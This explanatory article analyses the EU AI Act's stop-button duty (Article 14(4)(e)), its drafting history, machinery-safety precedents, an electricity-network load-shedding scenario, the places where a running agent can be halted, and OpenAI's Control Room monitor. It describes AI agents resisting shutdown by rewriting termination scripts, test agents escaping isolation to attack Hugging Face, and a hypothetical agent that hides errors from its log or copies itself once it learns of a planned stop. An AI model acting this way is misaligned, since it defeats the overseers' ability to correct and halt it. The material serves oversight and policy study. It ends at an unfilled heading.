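# The EU AI Act's stop-button requirement and AI models that might resist interruption

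## The stop-button rule and why resistance matters to it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, leaves most systems alone, and reserves its heaviest design requirements for "high-risk" systems. One of those requirements is human oversight, covered in Article 14. The article's fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do, and the last item, point (e), is the stop-button requirement, or stop duty. According to the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, overseers must be able "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the procedure must let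 the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act does not define "safe state". In engineering, the term roughly means a condition in which the stopped system causes no unacceptable harm. A lift that halts between floors with its brakes on is in a safe state, but an airliner that shuts down its engines at cruising altitude is not.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Perez finds that the EU clause leaves several questions open, including what counts as a safe state and what should happen when a system resists or evades the stop.

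### Roles and dates

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The class also includes AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, where the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it. The high-risk label does not ban a system, and a provider cannot avoid the label by putting a person in charge. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on the provider's intended purpose for the system and treats human oversight as a consequence of the label. Systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only narrow procedural or preparatory work,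 are exempt.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and, if necessary, stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, that person must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

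As of December 2026, the stop duty does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers would rely on and the national authorities meant to supervise providers were both late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Even after the relevant date, a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before it can generally market further units of the same design without meeting the new requirements, until the provider changes the design significantly.

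The Omnibus changed the date when the stop duty applies but not its wording. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts a copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its amendments are in article order and go from Article 11 to Article 17, skipping Article 14, which contains the stop duty. The Commission's consolidated version of 27 July 2026 therefore has Article 14(4)(e) in its original wording.

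### The model and the program around it

Much of the difficulty with stopping AI systems comes from a newer kind, the AI agent. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission describes them in its published answers to questions about the Act. It says an agent takes input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment, for example by "issuing function calls".

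An AI agent consists of a model, which takes in text (or images, or measurements) and produces more text, and an ordinary program that surrounds it. The program sends the model a description of the task, the current situation, and a list of tools with the format for requesting each. If the model's output contains a request in the right format, such as one to open a particular circuit breaker, the program carries it out, adds the result to the running text, and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program ends it. Without the program, the model cannot open a breaker.

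The Act similarly treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The stop-button requirement applies to high-risk systems, and so to the model and program together.

The split also suggests stopping an agent by having the program execute no further requests, so that whatever the model writes next has no effect. This is an external stop, meaning one that works through controls the model cannot alter and does not need the model's cooperation. The weak point is that the model may be able to alter those controls. Many agents have tools that can edit files, start processes or log in to other machines. If those tools can reach the program itself, or a server that could run a second copy, the model can request changes to the controls that are supposed to stop it.

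Barriers of this sort have already failed. Perez recounts an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills in July 2026, run with reduced safeguards, in which about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez describes the agents evading their isolation and an automated scorer, not resisting a shutdown order, but a halt that depends on containment works only if the containment holds.

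### Passive systems and systems that resist

Most machines are passive systems, meaning that they do not act to prevent, delay or undo their own stop, though a fault may keep them from stopping. For example, an escalator's brake can wear out or its button can jam, but the escalator does not react when someone reaches for the button.

Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by which a system prevents, delays or undoes its own interruption, whatever the cause. For example, an agent might rewrite the script meant to end its session, and some language models have done similar things in laboratory tests. The term does not imply that the system has motives or an inner life. The behaviour could result from training that rewarded finished tasks or from a badly worded instruction.

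Corrigibility means accepting correction, interruption and shutdown without trying to prevent them or to manipulate the people who order them. It describes how the system behaves, while an external stop is part of the equipment around the system. An agent that lacks corrigibility entirely could still halt every time if its tools give it no access to the switch.

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause that instruction. Without the usefulness condition, a program that does nothing would qualify. The condition against causing the instruction is needed because an agent that scored better when shut down might provoke its operators into pressing the button.

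Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Act covers them under the category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and their providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Providers can show compliance by following the EU Code of Practice, which includes loss of control among these risks. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a stop that works in the test may fail when the model is in use.

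### An agent in an electricity network

The operator of a regional electricity network might use an agent built on a frontier model. The agent reads measurements from substations and can shed load when the network is in danger, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers so that the rest keep their supply. The software company that built the agent and sells it under its own name is the provider. The network operator is the deployer, and the engineer on shift in the control room is the overseer. The firm that trained the underlying model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, and has separate obligations.

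Point 2 of Annex III lists AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The reason is that failure may endanger life and health "at large scale" (Recital 55). Since the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that a provider sells for emergency load shedding appears to meet both tests.

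Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which date from May 2026 and so predate that wording, the main test is whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Load shedding does this too, since overloaded lines and transformers overheat. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes from the class a tool that forecasts demand and one that warns the control centre of a coming outage but leaves the switching to the operator. It includes a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. These examples are hard to reconcile, because the list of exclusions also contains an anomaly detector whose findings go to a human operator for checking. The agent in the network is an easier case than any of them because it does the switching itself. Its provider could not avoid the classification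 by dividing it into modules that look harmless individually, because the European Commission would assess linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, and it expressly extends this to agents.

Two facts could still take the agent out of the high-risk class. The Commission reads point 2 as applying only where a Member State has identified the network operator as a critical entity under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the EU's law on the resilience of essential services, so the same agent at a small distributor without that status would fall outside. Under the draft, those who classify a system should also consider whether some backup already protects the infrastructure, so a provider might argue that automatic relays would shed the load anyway. If the operator is a critical entity and no separate scheme would do the agent's job in time, the agent is high-risk, and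 the stop duty applies to it from 2 December 2027, subject to the exception for older designs.

Now suppose two lines feed the region and one fails. The other is carrying 300 megawatts more than its rating, and its automatic protection will disconnect it within minutes. The agent starts disconnecting six districts of 50 megawatts each, one at a time, while sparing the circuits that feed hospitals. After the third district, the engineer notices that the fourth contains a dialysis clinic and presses stop. If the agent just stops, the line is still 150 megawatts over its limit. Unless somebody takes over quickly, the protection disconnects the line and the whole region loses power, including the hospitals. Even if the line holds, three districts have no power, and the agent that held the plan for reconnecting them has stopped.

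Pressing the button was reasonable, but it could still cause the harm the agent was there to prevent. Perez notes that even pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can injure riders. For the network, stopping all activity is not enough to reach a safe state. Perhaps a simple fixed routine could finish the cut without the model, or the engineer could receive the half-executed plan and the controls to complete it.

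This makes resistance harder to recognise. If the agent goes on disconnecting districts for thirty seconds after the engineer presses stop, it may be following an orderly wind-down that the provider designed, or it may be overriding the engineer. The engineer might not be able to tell which in time to act. The danger of stopping halfway is also an argument against stopping at all, and a model that can plan the load shedding can probably make that argument.

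Unlike a passive system, the agent might change its behavior before the stop signal arrives. Suppose its input includes a control room message about the engineer's plan to halt it at the next mistake. The model generates its next request from everything in its input, so the message may change that request. The agent might shed the remaining districts faster, leave an error out of the log, or start a second copy of itself on another server. All this can happen before anyone presses the button, so the right to press it may offer limited protection even if the button works.

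## What Article 14(4)(e) requires and who must comply

Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do: understand the system well enough to monitor it, stay alert to over-reliance on its output, interpret that output correctly, decide not to use the system or override its output, and, under point (e), stop it. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the system "shall be provided to the deployer in such a way that" overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do these things. The stop duty therefore falls on the provider, who must supply a system that overseers can stop, and it does not require anyone to stop it.

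### The clause phrase by phrase

"Enabled" could mean that a provider complies if the control exists, works on the day of delivery and appears in the manual, or it could mean that the person on shift must actually be able to halt the system with it. The first paragraph of Article 14 favours the second reading, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system for as long as it is in use. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues, drawing on philosophy and psychology, that an overseer needs real causal power over the system or its effects. It uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give that power, such as a stop button that malfunctions.

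The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the duty vary with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, which are the factors listed in Article 14(3). Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot might need a stop button or a manual control, while staff using a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. By that reasoning, the load-shedding agent in the electricity network needs a real stop, since it does the switching itself. But the provider makes the first judgement about what is proportionate. A provider might argue that a halt in the middle of an emergency is too dangerous to offer, and the text does not rule that argument out in advance.

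An engineer "intervenes" by telling the agent to skip the fourth district or by taking over the switching by hand, and "interrupts" by pressing stop. Both acts affect the running system, while the power in point (d) to override or reverse applies to the system's output. That power is of limited use with an agent whose program may carry out a request before anyone can reject it.

The "or" between "intervene" and "interrupt" is ambiguous. It may let the overseer choose, in which case the provider must supply both means, or it may let the provider choose, in which case a system that accepts corrections but cannot be halted would comply. The first reading seems better because the list sets out what overseers can do, but the clause does not settle it. The grammar also suggests that the stop button and the safe state apply only to "interrupt", so an intervention short of a halt would not have to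 meet the safe-state condition.

A "similar procedure" does not have to involve a physical button. A console command could qualify, as could revoking the digital keys that let the agent reach the substations. It is less clear how similar to a button the procedure must be. Pressing a button is quick and takes one action, but the clause sets no time limit or maximum number of steps. Even a typed request for the model to stop is arguably a procedure, although it works only if the model complies.

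The procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state", which is weaker than guaranteeing that it does. It is also unclear whether "safe state" refers to the software or to the things it controls. After the engineer's stop, the agent may be idle with its files intact while the network is still in danger. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which suggests that "safe state" refers to the system's surroundings. Perez adds that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which part of it somebody stopped (the model, the program or its access to tools) and on what the stop preserved. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey covers this.

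### How the wording developed

The stop button appeared in EU policy in a checklist in the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission. The checklist asked whether developers had provided for a "stop button" in AI that learns by itself and in AI that makes decisions autonomously. The draft also said that greater autonomy requires more testing and stricter governance, an idea kept in Article 14(3).

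The European Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft. The final, non-binding guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements, including "human agency and oversight", and an assessment list for checking them. After more than 350 stakeholders tested a prototype, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turned the list into a tool, also non-binding, for developers and deployers.

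The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a stop button as a legal requirement. The Council, which represents the national governments, approved its position in December 2022, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). The European Parliament approved its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, shows Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's text, and readers can compare both with the final Act.

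| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier on the overseers' abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Stop button or similar procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt in a safe state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exception where interference raises risk or worsens performance | No | Yes | No |

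Parliament's amendment 319 added the safe-state wording to the Commission's text. It also made an exception for cases where "the human interference increases the risks" or would harm performance, judged by the state of the art. It is unclear whether this exception would have excused a provider from building a stop at all or only allowed a system to keep running in a particular case. The performance exception was very broad, since almost any stop makes a system worse at its task.

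The final Act keeps the safe state requirement but drops the exception. The load-shedding agent's provider could have used the exception to argue that stopping halfway does more harm than carrying on. Under the final wording, that danger is mainly a reason to design a better stop, although the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" may still support part of the provider's argument.

None of these versions of the clause deals with a system that resists being stopped. Parliament's exception concerns harm done by the human who interferes. The early drafters came closest in a footnote in the 2018 draft, where the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence warned that an AI able to build ever more powerful successors without supervision might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had implemented those values carefully. The experts called the section on such long-term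 concerns "highly controversial" and could not agree on it. They did not connect these concerns to the stop button, which appears a dozen pages later. Recital 73 of the final Act does mention constraints that the system itself cannot override, but whether this extends the stop duty to resistance is a separate legal question.

### From the provider to the control room

Article 14(3) gives the provider two ways to supply oversight measures, which it may use separately or together. It can build them into the system before sale, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The second option means that part of the stop mechanism may not be included in what the provider sells, although Perez calls the stop duty the one place in the Act that requires the capacity to halt to be part of the system itself.

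For the load-shedding agent, the software company could build in a command that stops the agent from sending more switching requests. It could also specify that the network operator set its substations to refuse the agent's requests once the engineer presses stop. Only the operator controls the substations, but the software company, as the provider, still has to identify this measure before selling the agent.

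Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures to the deployer. Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which the provider must draw up before the system goes on the market, to assess which measures Article 14 calls for. Perez objects that the only technical measures these provisions name are those that help people interpret the system's output. A manual could therefore explain the agent's display at length but include very little on how to stop the agent. If a provider has no technical documentation at all and does not correct this, the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, must restrict, prohibit or recall the system under Article 83.

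Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose qualified overseers and give them authority and support. Parliament's 2023 text put the requirements for authority and support in Article 14 itself, alongside the design requirements. Under the final Act, the provider must supply the stop button, while the deployer must ensure that someone is allowed to press it. A network operator that made its engineers telephone a manager before every stop might therefore breach Article 26(2) even if its agent was compliant.

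Article 26(5) gives the deployer a separate duty to stop using the system in some cases. The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The organisation makes this decision when a stated condition is met, whereas Article 14(4)(e) concerns whether one person can stop the system at a given moment. The engineer who presses stop because of the dialysis clinic is using that ability. If the operator later finds that the agent keeps overlooking clinics, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use of the agent, which it might do when nothing is overloaded and a halt is easy.

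The provider may then have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system under Article 20 and inform others in the supply chain. If it learns of a serious incident, it must report the incident to the authority within fifteen days, or within ten if someone has died and two in certain other cases. As Perez points out, these rules set the order in which the parties inform one another but not the order in which they act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

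The provider can also change. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties for that system. Suppose the network operator rebuilds a large part of the agent while the software company continues to run it on its own servers. The operator is now the provider, although the software company may be better able to stop the agent. The software company must give the operator cooperation, information and reasonable technical access, but these duties are mainly meant to support conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. Under Article 25(4), a provider and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on the help the provider needs to comply, but the article has no rule on what they owe each other during a stop. The parties can fill that gap by contract.

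### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

Perez's main criticism is that the Act requires a stop capability but has no rules for using it. No provision specifies who may order a halt, what evidence or expertise that person needs, or what happens if the stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be unjustified. The Act also has no rule on restarting the system.

Article 26(5) does contain a trigger, but Perez calls it self-judging. The deployer decides whether it has reason to see a risk. It monitors the system against the provider's instructions, and the Act gives it no independent means of finding risks that the provider missed. In Korea, by contrast, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, whether or not the firm sees a risk.

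Perez also objects that no public authority has any power over the button. The authorities' powers mostly concern a system's presence on the market. They can require the operator of a non-compliant system to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. Under Article 82, they can also act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Perez acknowledges that they have one way to reach a system already in use, which is a recall, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of the system. An authority can therefore end a system's operation, but only through the operator, and not within minutes.

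This gap matters little in the control room, since no official could assess an overloaded line faster than the engineer on shift. It would matter a great deal if the same agent ran in dozens of networks and one operator discovered a dangerous fault. That operator would have to suspend its own use and report the problem, but it could not stop the agent in the other networks, and the authority could not do so quickly.

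The AI Act is a product-safety law, and such laws set general requirements and leave the detail to technical standards and the provider's instructions. Article 14(4)(e) covers exam graders, border-control tools and load-shedding agents, and no single list of stopping conditions could suit them all. The provider of a load-shedding agent is also likely to know better than legislators which readings show that the agent has gone wrong.

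This argument is persuasive about what the triggers should be, but less persuasive about whether anyone should have to write them down. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to describe in advance the conditions for a full shutdown, without dictating what those conditions should be. The EU could have required the same in the instructions for use. A standards body can specify how a stop button works, but it cannot give regulators the missing power to order its use.

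Perez's incident data support the criticism in general, but less clearly for agents. Two language models from different laboratories coded 1,213 cases of AI harm from a public database. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. In 340 of these, a stop was available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but lacked something, which Perez classifies as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

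Among agentic systems, by contrast, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. Article 14(4)(e) addresses the larger gap for these systems because it imposes a duty to build the capability to stop them. The numbers are small, however, and only six of the 30 cases involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Perez also warns that the coding of autonomy is less reliable than the rest of the coding.

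### Why the overseer may not press in time

Even with a working stop button and a clear rule, someone has to notice the danger and act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video of riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. A trained overseer should do better than untrained bystanders, but the danger on the escalator was in plain view, whereas the overseer of an AI system has to spot a fault in something that is usually right.

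Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. Article 14(4)(b) names this bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but awareness may not be enough. In the research that Sterz and colleagues review, people who trust a system too much miss its errors, and people who trust it too little, or are too sure of themselves, override correct output. Training and on-screen confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. But the review also cites cases in which human operators caught the machine's mistakes.

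Attention also fades when nothing happens. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. They conclude that such oversight is ineffective, because the overseer must be able to stay attentive as well as have the power to act. A reliable agent may make this worse. If the load-shedding agent handles a few emergencies a year and gets nearly all of them right, the engineer may go years without a reason to press stop and then have a minute or two to recognise one.

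The EU's data protection supervisor has similar doubts. Its TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common assumptions about human operators that the supervisor considers flawed, including that they have the authority to decide, have suitable means to override the system, and know what to do. Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act make much of this a legal requirement, but that does not guarantee it is true in a particular control room. The briefing also warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability. Some legal scholars call a person in that position a "liability sponge" because they take the blame for a system they had no real control over.

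The Act's form of oversight makes lapses of attention more serious. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a human who acts as a gate, without whom the system produces no decision, and a human who acts as a switch, who can redirect a system that otherwise runs by itself. The overseer with a stop button is a switch, so the system carries on whenever that person is distracted or unsure. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires something closer to a gate. The deployer may not act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

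A gate of that kind would probably be too slow for emergency load shedding, and in some systems even a switch is too slow. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which acts too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though people can set its limits beforehand, such as its sensitivity. The network operator could likewise give the agent a list of circuits it must never disconnect and configure the substations to enforce the list. If the dialysis clinic's circuit had been on it, the engineer would have had one less reason to press stop, but such a list covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

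## How machines and AI agents are stopped

Factories had stop buttons long before AI law mentioned them, and engineers have worked out in some detail what should happen after someone presses one. Much of that knowledge is in two international standards, ISO 13850, which covers the emergency stop, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, including the different ways of stopping them.

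### Emergency stops and stop categories

Under ISO 13850, as quoted by Perez, "a single human action" triggers an emergency stop, which "shall override all other functions". On a packaging line, one push of the red button must therefore halt the conveyor in any operating mode, without a menu or confirmation prompt.

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, so the machine coasts to rest or a mechanical brake stops it. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control, for instance by braking with its own motors, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

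The right stop category depends on the machine. Cutting the power is enough for a small drill, but a fast robot arm stops sooner if its motors brake it first. An arm holding an engine block over a workbench may need power to keep its grip. ISO 13850 permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power can move again.

Some processes cannot safely be stopped abruptly. A refinery holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a leak or explosion. Engineers therefore define the plant's safe state in advance, along with the sequence of steps for reaching it. Perez describes automatic shutdown systems that carry out those steps when a reading crosses a threshold. These systems have their own sensors, logic and valves. In a common design, a loss of power or signal, such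 as from a cut cable, also moves the plant towards its safe state.

A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The hand brakes were too few to hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. Nobody had marked that locomotive as essential, and when it caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, and the train, which had been standing for hours, rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

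An emergency stop must also work when the ordinary controls do not. If a software fault keeps a press cycling, a stop command that passes through the same software may have no effect. Engineers therefore give the emergency stop its own path to the power. Traditionally this was a wire from the button to the switch that feeds the motors, and today it is often a separate safety controller. These controllers also run software, which makes them a target. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Attackers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers.

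### What EU machinery law adds

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the EU's new law on machinery, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III requires at least one emergency stop device on most machines. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines on which the device would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop them any sooner. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The stop command must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases the device, which may allow the machine to be restarted but must not itself restart it. A stop may leave the power on if operations require it, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

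Two further rules in the annex come close to addressing AI that might resist interruption. Once somebody has given a stop command, the control system must not prevent the machine from stopping. If a machine's behaviour can evolve by itself, the machine must stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act has almost none of this detail. It has no rule that a stop command must stay in effect, and none on what releasing the button may do. The machinery law's exemption is also much narrower than the exception for harmful interference that the European Parliament wanted in the AI Act, because it depends only on whether a stop device would reduce the risk, not on the machine's performance.

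### What the tradition takes for granted

The machinery rules assume a passive system. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. Engineers can calculate both. A train's stopping distance is roughly v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. Decelerating at 1 m/s², a train needs about 990 metres to stop from 160 kilometres an hour and about 250 metres from half that speed. Railways can use this distance to space their trains, and a train does nothing to lengthen it when it is about to be stopped.

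Faults are harder to predict, but engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks and install a second one. This works as long as the two relays rarely fail together.

People have deliberately made machines defeat safeguards. Volkswagen managers and engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and somebody wrote the Triton malware. But a capable AI agent might interfere with its stop mechanism without anybody having planned it, for reasons that depend on its goals and training. A second relay is of little use if the agent's tools can reach both relays.

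### Six places to halt an agent

Switching off one motor stops an escalator, but an AI agent's parts usually run on several machines, often owned by different firms. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent.

| Site | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves running or undone | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model generates nothing further | Instructions already issued, which other systems may still carry out | Model provider |
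| Tool interfaces | The program loses access to a tool or service | The program, which may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops | The model, and the possibility of starting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with its tool calls already issued | Model provider |
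| Compute hardware | The agent's operators lose access to processors | Chips they already have, since export controls cover buying chips and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The equipment goes dark | Effects on other systems; the logs may be corrupted | Utility or data centre |

The list is incomplete and does not give the order for a shutdown. When OpenAI's test agents broke out in July 2026, they communicated through a shared store of software components that they should have been able to read but not modify. Perez counts that channel as another site because closing it would have cut the agents off from one another.

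Most of these halts need only ordinary measures, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, but each one stops only part of the system. If a provider stops the model, the program calling it may still have twenty requests in a queue. A deployer can shut down the program, but another copy of it can still call the model.

Stopping the agent, at any site, does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to regain capacity. A useful stop therefore needs a record of the agent's actions, kept where the agent cannot edit it, so that people know what to repair.

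It also matters who can issue the stop command. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Perez describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that stop commands need authentication that operates independently of the agent. A physical button in a locked control room partly meets this need, because only people with access to the room can press it.

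### A stop sequence for the electricity network

In the load-shedding example, the engineer presses stop when three of the six districts are disconnected and the line is still 150 megawatts over its limit. If the software company runs the agent's program on its own servers and the model runs in the data centre of the firm that trained it, the network operator directly controls only one of the six sites, the interfaces to its own substations. That is the best place to begin, because the agent can open a breaker only through the substations. A workable sequence might go as follows.

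1. **The substations stop accepting the agent's requests.** The button acts on a gateway that belongs to the network operator. The gateway refuses everything that carries the agent's credentials and discards any requests still in its queue. The operator can do this in a second or two without telephoning another company.

2. **A fixed routine takes over the load shedding.** This is an ordinary program with no model in it. It takes the line's loading and the breaker positions directly from the substations, since the agent's own log may be wrong. With the fourth district excluded because of the dialysis clinic, it disconnects the fifth, the sixth and a substitute of about 50 megawatts from a list that engineers drew up in advance.

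3. **The engineer checks what happened.** The request to disconnect the fourth district may have reached its breaker just before the gateway closed. If so, the clinic is without power, and the engineer can reconnect the district as soon as the routine has shed enough load elsewhere.

4. **The software company stops the program.** It first copies the logs and the half-executed plan, and it also turns off automatic restart. Cloud services routinely restart a program that has stopped unexpectedly, which would undo the halt even with a perfectly passive agent.

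5. **The model provider blocks the agent's account.** It leaves its servers running because other customers depend on them.

6. **The operator restores supply.** It reconnects the districts as capacity returns, and it decides separately whether and when the agent may run again.

The fixed routine should run alongside the agent from the beginning, receiving the same measurements but sending no commands. If it starts only when the button is pressed, it may fail to load after the gateway has closed, and then the line trips and the region loses power. The routine must also keep monitoring the line after the stop, because rising evening demand may push a line that was within its limit at five o'clock over that limit by six. The train at Lac-Mégantic was similarly secure only while its air brakes held.

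The agent's stop resembles a category 0 stop in the machinery standard, because the agent immediately loses all power to act. The network's stop is closer to category 2, since the network stays energised and under control.

The provider could instead let the agent finish the job in an orderly way and then shut down. The agent would probably choose districts better that way, but this relies on the model to stop itself. Closing the gateway also removes doubt about whether the agent is winding down or overriding the engineer, because any automatic switching after the stop comes from the fixed routine.

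The drawback is that the routine has only its list of circuits to work from, so its decisions are cruder and it may disconnect more customers than necessary. This seems acceptable for a few minutes. The gateway must control the agent's access to messaging as well as to the breakers, and a stop must revoke both. Otherwise, an agent that can message field crews could ask a technician to open a switch by hand.

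### How fast a laboratory can halt its own models

The model provider in step 5 needs a way to stop one job among thousands. OpenAI has built one for its research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output, including the training and testing of agents, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports as background that an AI had got round its restrictions and that an alert had failed to produce the expected stop.

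凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software uses a temporary copy of the permissions that may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

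If Control Room fails, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. This follows the same principle as the process plant, where a lost signal means stop. It also keeps an agent from evading the system by disabling Control Room, since that would cut off the agent's own model. Research jobs lose some computing time when this happens, but the same design would be dangerous if an agent were in charge of an overloaded line and nothing else could take over.

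Control Room is one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containment in sealed test environments as the main protection during research. Training takes place without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

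An agent that disconnects a district every ten seconds could disconnect all three remaining districts within 35 seconds, so a halt of this kind could not replace the gateway at the substations. The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or monitor intervenes. A faster switch would not have shortened the four days that OpenAI needed to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, starting with all those that involve frontier models. Models that serve the public have separate arrangements for taking them offline, according to 凤凰网, so the engineer's stop would depend on those.

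### Off-switches in chips

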